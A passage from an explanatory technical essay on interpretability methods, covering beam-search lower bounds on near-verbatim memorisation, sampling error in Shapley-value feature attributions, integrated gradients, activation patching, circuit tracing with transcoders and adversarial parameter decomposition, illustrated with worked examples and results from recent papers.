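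A failed search can still be a sign that the model's prediction may be wrong. On the hospital data, the search ran out of steps for 30 percent of the patients the model wrongly predicted would die, compared with 7 percent of those it correctly predicted would die. But a failure doesn't prove that no small set of evidence exists, because beam search may have discarded it.

### Reading the result as a lower bound

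Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, account for this limitation in their conclusions. They study how likely a language model is to reproduce a passage from its training data almost word for word. They give the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the passage and estimate the probability that its next 50 are within five edits of the original.

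An exact answer would require adding up the probabilities of all texts close enough to the original. There would be more than a trillion of them even if the only edits allowed were two token substitutions. When the probability is 0.001, sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate it reliably. Beam search with a width of 20 takes about as much compute as 20 samples and returns up to 800 likely continuations. Cooper and colleagues keep the continuations that are close to the original and add up their probabilities.

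Like a probability computed from only some of a prover's proofs, this sum can't be too high, because the continuations are all different texts and the model gives the exact probability of each. A poor search can therefore make the lower bound less informative, but it can't make it wrong. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact wording had a probability of 0.143, while the probability of a near copy was at least 0.716. Counting near copies also raised the share of Wikipedia passages that the largest model tested would reproduce with a probability of at least 0.001, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

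A low bound does not show that the model hasn't memorised a passage, because the bound can be zero even for a memorised passage if the beam search discards every close continuation. One version of the method also gives an upper bound by adding the probability of the discarded branches that could still have led to a near copy, but this upper bound is often too loose to be useful.

Beam-search explanations of neurons and decisions give one-sided bounds in the same way. The score of a neuron's formula is exact, so the best formula must score at least as high. Similarly, running the model on a set of evidence shows whether that set reproduces a prediction. Showing that no better formula or smaller set exists requires an exhaustive search or a bound in the other direction. A partial sum is a safe lower bound only if the missing terms can't be negative. This condition fails for many feature attributions,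 because one input can raise a score while another lowers it.

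## How many samples does a feature attribution need?

The number of samples needed depends mainly on how close together the attributions are. With twenty features, a standard guarantee requires about 5,350 random orders of the features to bring every attribution within 0.05 of its exact value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking two features whose attributions differ by 0.01 can take a hundred times as many. Even exact attributions sometimes credit a feature that made no difference to the decision, and more samples can't correct that.

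### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest attribution method removes one feature at a time, usually by replacing its value with a neutral or average one, and records how much the output changes. It needs only one extra run of the model per feature, but it misses features that can substitute for one another.

Suppose a model flags a card payment if the payment is unusually large (a) and goes to a new recipient (b), or if the owner has reported the card stolen (d). For one payment, all three are true. Removing a or b doesn't change the output, because d is enough to flag the payment. Removing d doesn't change it either, because a and b are enough together. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of zero, although together they fully account for the flag.

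Duplicated information has the same effect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a credit model with two indicators of the same missed payment. Each indicator adds nothing once the model has the other, so each gets zero attribution, even though the missed payment matters. *TempShap* (2026) planted pairs of redundant features in artificial time series and found that removing one feature at a time captured only about half of each pair's joint value. The shortfall disappeared when the two features were only weakly correlated.

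### The Shapley value

The Shapley value avoids this problem by also measuring what a feature adds when others are missing. It works like Data Shapley, but with features joining one at a time instead of training examples: a feature's value is its average contribution to the output over all possible orders. The payment example has six orders:

| Order | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d | 0 | 1 | 0 |
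| b, a, d | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a, d, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, d, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d, a, b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| d, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The stolen card gets most of the credit because it is enough on its own, while the size and the recipient matter only together. One-at-a-time removal measures only what a feature contributes when it is added last, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as a Shapley estimate from a single subset.

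An equivalent formula uses subsets instead of orders. If v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. He proved that it is the only division that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players with identical contributions get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares from two games can be added. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied it to model predictions under the name SHAP.

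Exact attribution is difficult because v needs a value for every subset of features, and twenty features have just over a million subsets. Fast exact methods exist for some models, such as decision trees, but developers use sampling for most others.

### Sampling orders and subsets

Permutation sampling draws some orders at random and averages the contributions over them. In the payment example, d contributes nothing in two of the six orders, so with two random draws it gets a value of zero with probability 1/9. The explanation would then attribute the flag entirely to the size and the recipient, and an investigator would see no sign that the stolen card mattered. The values would still add up to 1, because the contributions add up to 1 in every order.

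Paired sampling also uses the reverse of each order it draws. If d comes last in one order, it comes first in the reverse, so d always gets at least half the credit. One pair is still too few here, because it always gives zero credit to a, b or both.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact values for any model in which features interact at most two at a time. The payment rule is outside this class because, written as arithmetic, it is ab + d − abd, and the last term involves all three features. The theorem also provides a simple test, since a model must have interactions among three or more features if two such pairs of orders give different values.

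KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, samples subsets of the features. It fits one number to each feature so that the numbers in each sampled subset add up as closely as possible to the model's output for that subset. The numbers for all the features must add up to the full output. The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets. If every subset is included, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values.

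KernelSHAP can also miss the stolen card when it samples few subsets. Suppose it draws {a}, which gives an output of 0, and {a, b}, which gives 1. The only attributions that fit both outputs are 0 for a and 1 for b, which leaves 0 for d. Pairing adds the complements of these subsets, {b, d} and {d}, which both give 1. The best fit is then 0 for a and one half each for b and d.

Pairing worked well in practice long before anyone could explain why. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove in *PolySHAP* that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same values as a fit with an extra term for every pair of features. They also tested fits with terms for groups of three, on 15 combinations of models and data with 8 to 101 features. These terms often reduced the error further when there were few features. The improvement was modest with 60 or more features, because 60 features already have 34,220 groups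 of three and the fit could include only a few of them.

Whether pairing reduces error for a given number of model runs depends on the model. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples, but they compare n pairs with n single subsets, which take half as many runs. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, compare methods at an equal number of runs and show that, for a closely related estimator, pairing reduces the average squared error if the output for a subset times the output for its complement is positive on average. In the payment example, this product is 1 for {d} and {a, b} and 0 for the other two pairs, so pairing helps. It may not help when outputs can be negative.

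All these methods converge slowly, since halving the error takes about four times as many samples, but they scale well with the number of features. Li and colleagues prove that the number of model runs needed for a given total error grows in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the features therefore doubles the runs, whereas it squares the number of runs needed for exact computation.

Software can also estimate its own sampling error. Mayer and Wüthrich derive standard error formulas for sampling feature orders and for sampling feature subsets, as KernelSHAP does. In a test with four features, the formulas were already accurate at 256 samples. In a test with ten features, a pair of orders gave a smaller error than a pair of subsets but took 20 model runs instead of 2. With the same number of model runs, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

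### How many orders are enough

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a bound that separates two sources of error. They use Shapley values to choose which sentences a language model should see before it answers a question. Testing every set of sentences on the language model would take too long, so they train a small network to predict how useful a set would be. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every sentence's value is at most

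B·√(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε.

Here n is the number of sentences, M is the number of random orders, and usefulness ranges from 0 to B. The small network's prediction is off by at most ε for any set.

The first term is the sampling error. One sentence's contribution in one order lies between −B and B, and a standard inequality limits how far the average of M such numbers can be from the true mean. The logarithm contains n because the guarantee covers all the sentences at once. The second term comes from the small network. A contribution is the difference between two predictions, each off by up to ε, so it can be off by up to 2ε. Drawing more orders reduces only the first term, so if ε is 0.05, the guarantee can never be tighter than 0.1.

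With B = 1, n = 20, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0, a sampling error of at most 0.05 requires

M = 2 ln(800)/0.05² ≈ 5,350 orders.

Each order takes about 20 evaluations, so the total is roughly 107,000, about a tenth of what the exact calculation would need.

This is a worst-case figure, and typical errors are smaller. For the three features of the payment example, the bound requires about 3,830 orders, but after about 340 the estimate for d would be within 0.05 of 2/3 in 95 percent of runs. Many applications use far fewer. Chen and colleagues draw 50 orders for questions with about ten sentences. With 50 orders, if usefulness ranges from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees only that each value is within 0.49 of the exact one for their network. In one of their tests, sampled Shapley values needed about 400 orders to find as many of the relevant sentences as one-at-a-time removal did, so a better method with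 too few samples can do worse than a simple method computed exactly.

People often read an attribution as a ranking, and a stable ranking depends on the gaps between neighbouring values. Suppose a lender's notice lists the four features with the highest values. The list is certain to be right if every error is less than half the gap between the fourth and fifth values. Chen and colleagues show that this takes

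M ≥ 8B² ln(2n/δ)/(gap − 4ε)²

orders, and that the gap must be larger than 4ε. With the numbers above, a gap of 0.1 again requires about 5,350 orders. A gap of 0.01 requires about 535,000, or more than ten million evaluations. At that point it would be cheaper to evaluate all million or so subsets and get the exact values. If two values are equal, as for a and b in the payment example, no number of samples will settle their order, and software that ranks them anyway is choosing at random.

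Some stopping rules ignore the gaps between features' values. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) stops sampling once the largest standard error falls below a small fraction, such as 2.5 percent, of the spread between the highest and lowest values. If the values range from 0 to 0.4, sampling can stop with a standard error of almost 0.01, which is too large to rank two features whose values are 0.005 apart. The method takes up to 85 percent less time than earlier ones. Its attributions for whole datasets had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an established method, but that method also relies on sampling, so the comparison can't reveal errors that both share.

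### What a sum check can show

Checking that sampled Shapley values add up to the total change in the output does not show whether they are accurate. Exact Shapley values have this sum, but so do poor estimates, including the one that gives zero to the stolen card. The contributions in each order add up to the total automatically, and KernelSHAP imposes the sum as a condition of the fit.

The test is more useful for integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017 for neural networks and other models with smooth outputs. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Like one-at-a-time removal, the gradient at the input can miss features that matter. For example, if a, b and d can take any value between 0 and 1, and the output is ab + d − abd, all three gradients are zero when all three features are 1.

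Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradients along a path from a baseline, here 0 for every feature, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature. When all three features equal t, the gradient is t − t² for a and for b, and 1 − t² for d. The averages over t from 0 to 1 are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. These match the Shapley values for this function, although the two methods usually differ for neural networks.

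A computer can evaluate the gradients at only a limited number of points. The table shows the result of dividing the path into equal steps and using the gradient at the end of each.

| Steps | a | b | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.615 | 0.945 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.662 | 0.995 |
| Exact | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 1 |

The exact values must add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so a sum of 0.625 means that two steps are too few. Passing this check doesn't prove that the values are right, because errors can cancel. Using only the gradient at t = 2/3 gives 2/9, 2/9 and 5/9, which add up to exactly 1 although all three are wrong. The check also doesn't test whether the baseline was a sensible choice.

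### Evidence from real models

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested how well attributions work for models that read a short text and return a probability for each option in a list. When a user asked in Portuguese for notifications about events in their calendar, the model gave the option for setting a calendar entry a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word did not change the decision. In a question about the time difference between California and New York, the word "horária" accounted for nearly all of the probability. The model was almost certain both times, so its confidence did not indicate which decision had redundant support.

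Brom and Weigang split each text into at most eight parts, which made it practical to compute exact Shapley values. As with some of the logical provers, they did not need to approximate. The exact calculation took a median of 64 model runs per decision, compared with 514 for KernelSHAP at the setting they tested.

Rankings were compared by deleting the parts of a text from most to least important and measuring how quickly the model's support for its decision fell. Each ranking was scored by the percentage of all other possible deletion orders for the same text that it beat. The exact Shapley ranking beat about 92 percent of them on average. It scored 5 to 23 percentage points higher than ranking parts by removing them one at a time, across all six comparisons, and about one point higher than KernelSHAP. For these short texts, accounting for redundancy between parts mattered much more than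 KernelSHAP's remaining sampling error.

One of the models is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to two decimals. Removing a word often left the rounded probability at 1.00, so one-at-a-time removal gave most parts of the text a value of exactly zero. The resulting ranking beat only 71 to 75 percent of the orders, compared with 94 to 96 percent for the Shapley ranking.

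Rounding also made the margins of error unreliable. Brom and Weigang rounded the outputs of an open model in the same way and calculated 90 percent intervals for its Shapley values. KernelSHAP's intervals contained the exact value about 90 percent of the time with unrounded outputs, but only 59 to 63 percent with rounded ones. These intervals account for the random choice of subsets but not for flaws in the model's outputs.

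An explanation can also be stable without describing the model well. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP to select a model's most important features, then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from them. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the output that the formula reproduces. Stability measures how little the formula's coefficients change across resamples of the data, with 1 meaning no change. For a model of bicycle rentals, stability was 0.89 but fidelity only 0.40, so the formula changed little between samples but missed most of the variation in the model's output. For a model of house prices, fidelity was higher (0.78) and stability lower (0.64). These figures describe the linear formula, not the SHAP ranking, but they show why getting similar answers from repeated calculations is weak evidence that the answers are faithful.

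### When exact values mislead

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can mislead. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. They construct classifiers for which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one gets zero.

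An irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value. Suppose a lender approves every application unless the applicant has no job and is in debt. An applicant with a job and a debt is approved, and the job alone guarantees this. A common way to calculate v is to average the output over the possible values of the missing features. If each feature is equally likely to be true or false, the chance of approval is 3/4 when nothing is known, 1 given the job, 1/2 given the debt, and 1 given both. Adding the debt first lowers the chance by 1/4, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −1/8. The job's is 3/8. An applicant who saw these values might conclude that paying off the debt would have made approval more likely, even though the job already guaranteed it.

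One reply is that the problem is the choice of v, not Shapley's formula. Suppose v is instead 1 when the known features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The job then gets 1 and the debt gets 0, while the payment example keeps its values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Marques-Silva and colleagues later proposed a version of SHAP based on this idea. It removes the known counterexamples, but checking whether a set of features guarantees an output can be very hard for a large model.

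Another reply is that the debt's negative value correctly measures how much the debt shifts the expected output on average, which is a different question. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how much a feature contributes and whether the model could do without it. A feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant once all the others are known. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared average contribution with responsibility for single incidents in recommender systems, which pass items through several controls before showing them to users. It treats a control as responsible if changing it would have changed the outcome, possibly after a small change to other controls. When the system had included an item, the control with the highest exact Shapley score was among those responsible in 96 to 100 percent of incidents.

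Both replies are sound, but whoever presents the numbers needs to state how the method treats missing features. Without that statement, it isn't safe to take a feature with a large value as a reason for the decision, as readers usually will. The starting point matters too, because Shapley values divide up only the difference between the output with no features and the output with all of them. When Brom and Weigang gave one of their models no text, it chose the same option as it did with the full text in 42 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. Those choices reflect a preference learned in training, which Shapley values don't attribute to any word in the text.

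Removing features also creates inputs unlike those a model receives in normal use. If the model behaves differently on them, the attribution can fail to show what its decisions in normal use depend on. Even a correct attribution only relates inputs to outputs, so researchers have to ablate parts of the network to find the steps in between.

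## Does a pruned circuit still describe how a network computes its output?

A pruned circuit usually includes some of the steps the network uses but leaves out many others that affect the output. In one small language model, six parts were enough to reproduce the model's choice of pronoun, but it took 150 to reproduce that choice under the most damaging partial removals of the rest of the model. Researchers disagree about how many of the extra parts belong in an explanation and whether a full account is worth pursuing.

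Most circuits are case B explanations, because the whole network computes the output and pruning shortens only the explanation.

### Patching one part at a time

Language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. To find out which parts matter for an output, researchers often use activation patching. They run the network on a "clean" prompt, such as "The princess lost", and on a "corrupted" one, such as "The prince lost". They then repeat the clean run with one part's values replaced by those from the corrupted run. If the probability of "her" falls, that part carried information about the difference between the prompts. Each part has to be tested separately, so testing 10,000 parts takes 10,000 patched runs for each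 pair of prompts.

Which parts a researcher finds depends on the direction of the replacement. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings the output back. If the output needs both parts, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one does nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR and AND gates, and combines both directions to find them.

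A circuit's test score also depends on which values replace the parts it omits. A LessWrong post, *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics 1*, gives the example of a part that has the same nonzero value on every prompt. Setting it to zero may ruin the output, while giving it the value from another prompt changes nothing. A circuit that omits this part could therefore do very badly on the first test and very well on the second.

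The post also discusses a strict definition of completeness by Wang and colleagues. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its parts from both the circuit and the full network leaves the two performing about equally well. A circuit that omits a backup fails this test, because the full network still works when the main part is removed and the circuit doesn't. But a circuit of 150 parts has too many subsets to check them all.

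Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating each effect from a gradient:

effect ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient of the output.

One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate every part's effect on the output. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the clean value and the corrupted one, and attention often breaks this assumption. Attention uses a function called softmax to turn scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a network attends to one of two positions because that position's score is 8 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. Removing the lead would cut the weight to 0.5. But at a lead of 8 the softmax curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.00034, so the estimated change is only 8 × 0.00034, or about 0.003. A researcher who pruned by this estimate would discard the part that produces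 the lead, even though removing it halves the weight.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that gradient estimates systematically understate effects in saturated attention like this. Taking the gradient at the corrupted end instead would give an estimate of 2, four times the true effect.

### Replacing the MLPs with something readable

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built circuits from transcoders instead. A transcoder is a second network that is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Its units, called features, often match a recognisable concept. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active on any input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to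 the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, a learned approximation of the original. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80 percent confident.

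For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each correction becomes an error node, a fixed quantity with no incoming connections in the graph. They also freeze the attention weights at the values from the original run. The error nodes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

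Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights, so their graphs also can't explain where the model attends. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but hardly any influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

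Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that comes from the prompt along paths without error nodes.

Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from features and 20 percent from error nodes, and the features get 75 percent of theirs from the prompt and 25 percent from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is higher, (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/(1 + 0.8) = 0.78, because it gives partial credit for paths that start at an error node but reach the output through features.

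A replacement model could score well on both measures and still reach its outputs by a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by shifting the original model's activations in the direction of a feature and checking whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

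Before pruning, a graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine nodes in ten, and the graph then explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### How much the smaller graphs leave out

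*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a model that produces images by removing noise in steps. Each graph explains the value of one feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, at one position and one step. Expanding every node would take too long, so the search stops after 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one graphics card. Truncation-error nodes represent the connections from features that the search didn't expand.

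A typical graph for an image feature starts with about 10,000 nodes. Merging positions where the same feature appears reduces this to 900 to 1,000 nodes, with 270,000 to 410,000 connections. Pruning then keeps the features that account for 80 percent of the influence on the target and the connections that account for 98 percent of what remains. This leaves roughly 400 nodes and a tenth of the connections.

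In the full graph, the contributions add up exactly to the target feature's value, apart from a constant. Pruning increases the average relative error by only about 4 percentage points. But as with integrated gradients, the individual contributions can be wrong even when their sum is nearly correct, because errors can cancel.

Interventions provide better evidence. In ten experiments, Mazur and colleagues changed features from a graph, and people compared the resulting images with the originals without knowing which change the researchers had made. In one comparison, the researchers tried to stop the model from giving an object its usual colour. Changing features from the graph achieved this more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. These results show that the graphs included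 features that matter, but not how many such features they left out. The case studies also came from an exploratory search through about 150 graphs, so they don't show how often graphs are right.

In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) measured the loss more directly in two language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They first ranked transcoder features by ablating them one at a time. Thousands of features were active, but on average only about 255 in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect when ablated. The others were redundant, or the rest of the network compensated for their removal.

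Ablation therefore couldn't rank most of the features, and beyond about 200 it was no better than choosing at random. The gradient estimate did better despite its false negatives, because it could still distinguish features of medium importance from those of low importance. With 200 features, the divergence between the circuit's output and the full Llama model's was 0.85 for the gradient method and 1.22 for ablation, where 0 means identical outputs.

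Neither method accounts for features that matter only together, so Chen and colleagues added a step that compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects. In Llama, a feature that detects words beginning with J fell just short of the cut-off. The extra step kept this feature because it strengthened others, including one that detects given names.

Even with this step, circuits small enough to read lost much of the behaviour. The table shows how much of the full model's preference for the right name the circuits recovered on average.

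| Features kept per prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 34% |
| 100 | 35% | 40% |
| 200 | 43% | 55% |

The Gemma results had a standard deviation of 46 percentage points at 200 features, so the average of 55 percent is a poor predictor of the result for any particular prompt.

A circuit can score much better if the test checks only the model's most probable tokens. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, can reproduce these tokens. Reproducing them is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes most of the computation.

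### A stable ranking can be wrong

Researchers sometimes trust a ranking of a network's parts because it hardly changes when they recalculate it from different data. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether this trust is justified. They ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices by importance. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. They measured stability by comparing rankings based on 8 and 128 texts. To test the ranking itself, they set the 30 percent of rows ranked least important to zero and measured the damage.

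The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a good ranking should keep it low.

| Ranking method | Rank correlation | Perplexity after removing the "unimportant" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights and inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
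| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |

Removing the rows that Wanda ranked as unimportant left Llama with a higher perplexity than a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Wanda ranks rows by the sizes of their weights and inputs. These are easy to measure consistently, but a row with small values can still be essential.

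LRP, which passes the output's score back through the layers and divides it among their inputs, was the least stable method but did far better than Wanda. LRP came first on Eswar and colleagues' overall measure, which also includes the damage from removing the most important rows. That measure may exaggerate LRP's lead, because removing the top rows broke the model under every method, and differences in perplexity between broken models mean little.

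Even a ranking that passes such a test may not identify a unique circuit, as a second experiment shows. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and found that setting some of them to zero made models refuse requests involving hate or crime. Removing random rows from the same layers did not have this effect. Ranking rows with LRP and with integrated gradients gave largely different sets, but zeroing either set produced refusals, so it would be wrong to call either one "the refusal mechanism". Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows are sufficient and specific, and did not test whether they are necessary.

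### Dividing up the network's own weights

A transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the network's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent detects one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output, scaled by how strongly the input pattern is present. A remainder term makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix.

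The method divided 24 matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were used, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

To identify which subcomponents the model needs, a second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each one at each position. If the importance is g, training multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1, called a mask, and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. Other penalties keep the importance values low, so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible on each input.

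The output has to stay the same whichever combination of unneeded subcomponents is removed. Removing all of them at once would be an easier test, but it can miss subcomponents that cancel out. Suppose a model's score for "her" is 3, the sum of contributions of 3, 2 and −2 from three subcomponents. Removing the 2 and the −2 together leaves the score at 3, so both seem unneeded, but removing only the −2 raises the score to 5. An explanation that omitted both would give the right score but wrongly predict the effect of removing only one.

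A decomposition that explains nothing could also pass the easier test. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training text that gives the right output for that text, and label all the other sets unneeded. Keeping only the "needed" set would reproduce the model's output perfectly, even though the invented weights have nothing to do with how the model works. If the other sets can also be partly or fully on, they interfere with one another and the decomposition fails.

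Transcoders show a milder version of this problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders more features, they used nearly all of them, often by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. The researchers' method kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents, even with eight times the capacity.

The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If the model needs parts A and B for one text, and B and C for another, keeping A, B and C should give the right output for both. Researchers could then build an account of the whole model from explanations of single texts.

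### Random and worst-case removal

Nobody can test every combination of thousands of subcomponents, so training uses two kinds of sample. Random sampling picks a random strength for each unneeded subcomponent. Worst-case sampling uses gradients to adjust the strengths step by step toward the combination that changes the output most.

The two tests can give very different results. Suppose 50 unneeded parts each raise a score by 1 and another 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 leaves the score unchanged. Setting each part to a random strength between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the parts that lower the score raises it by 50, but random sampling would almost never produce that combination.

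On the language model, random masks increased the average prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84. Using the importance values as masks, which turns the unneeded subcomponents off as far as the method allows, increased it to 2.99. The original model reached that error less than a tenth of the way through training, so the subcomponents labelled as needed don't capture everything it learned. Random masks probably do less damage because they leave unneeded subcomponents at about half strength on average.

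The worst-case test's result depends on how long the search runs. The table shows how far the masked model's output diverged from the original's, where 0 means no difference.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Like beam search, this search can find a damaging combination but can't prove that no worse one exists. A decomposition may pass after 20 steps and fail badly after 160, as this one did.

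Full robustness may also be the wrong goal. Thousands of inactive parts can each have a tiny effect that normally disappears in the noise, and a determined search could find a combination whose effects add up to change the output. A circuit that had to withstand this would include parts that most people would consider irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that people might realistically make when studying or editing the model.

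### Six parts or 150?

The decomposition still leaves hundreds of active subcomponents on a typical prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues prune again to explain a single prediction. The strict version of this pruning keeps enough subcomponents for the prediction to hold under random and worst-case masks. The lenient version requires the right prediction only when the importance values are used as masks. The table shows the probability of the correct pronoun after "The princess lost" and "The prince lost".

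| Prediction | Pruning | Parts | Full model | Importance values as masks | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | Strict | 150 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "her" | Lenient | 6 | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| "his" | Strict | 160 | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph for "her" is easy to understand. Four parts carry the information that a princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost", and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. All six are almost exactly the strongest paths in the 150-part graph. Removing one of the four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", so the model uses at least that path to choose "her".

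But the six-part graph gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is one sign that the graph is incomplete. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress other pathways that would lead to different words. The 150-part graph also gives "her" too high a probability when the importance values are used as masks, probably because pruning rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's 0.586. Neither graph is therefore a good guide to how close the model came to choosing another word.

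Pruning with random masks alone did not fix the problem. It produced a 14-part graph for "her", but the probability still fell below 0.0005 under worst-case masks.

Another of the paper's examples uses an ordinary ablation to partly answer the objection that worst-case masks create situations that never occur in the real model. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Strict pruning kept 158 parts and lenient pruning kept 14. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the subcomponents of the second layer's attention output at "v" from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the 158-part graph, the probability was about 1.000 with importance values as masks and 0.021 with worst-case masks. A researcher relying on the lenient test would have concluded that this step didn't matter, although the full model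 depends on it heavily.

Small graphs can still be informative. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt using only the six parts from the lenient graph for "his", the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default.

Even a strict graph with 150 parts doesn't capture everything relevant, since worst-case masks still reduce the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. The connections between parts are gradient estimates of how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, and they can miss effects in saturated attention. They don't give the function that relates the parts, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues also traced only a few short prompts by hand, in a model thousands of times smaller than the largest ones in use.

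### Is a complete account possible or necessary?

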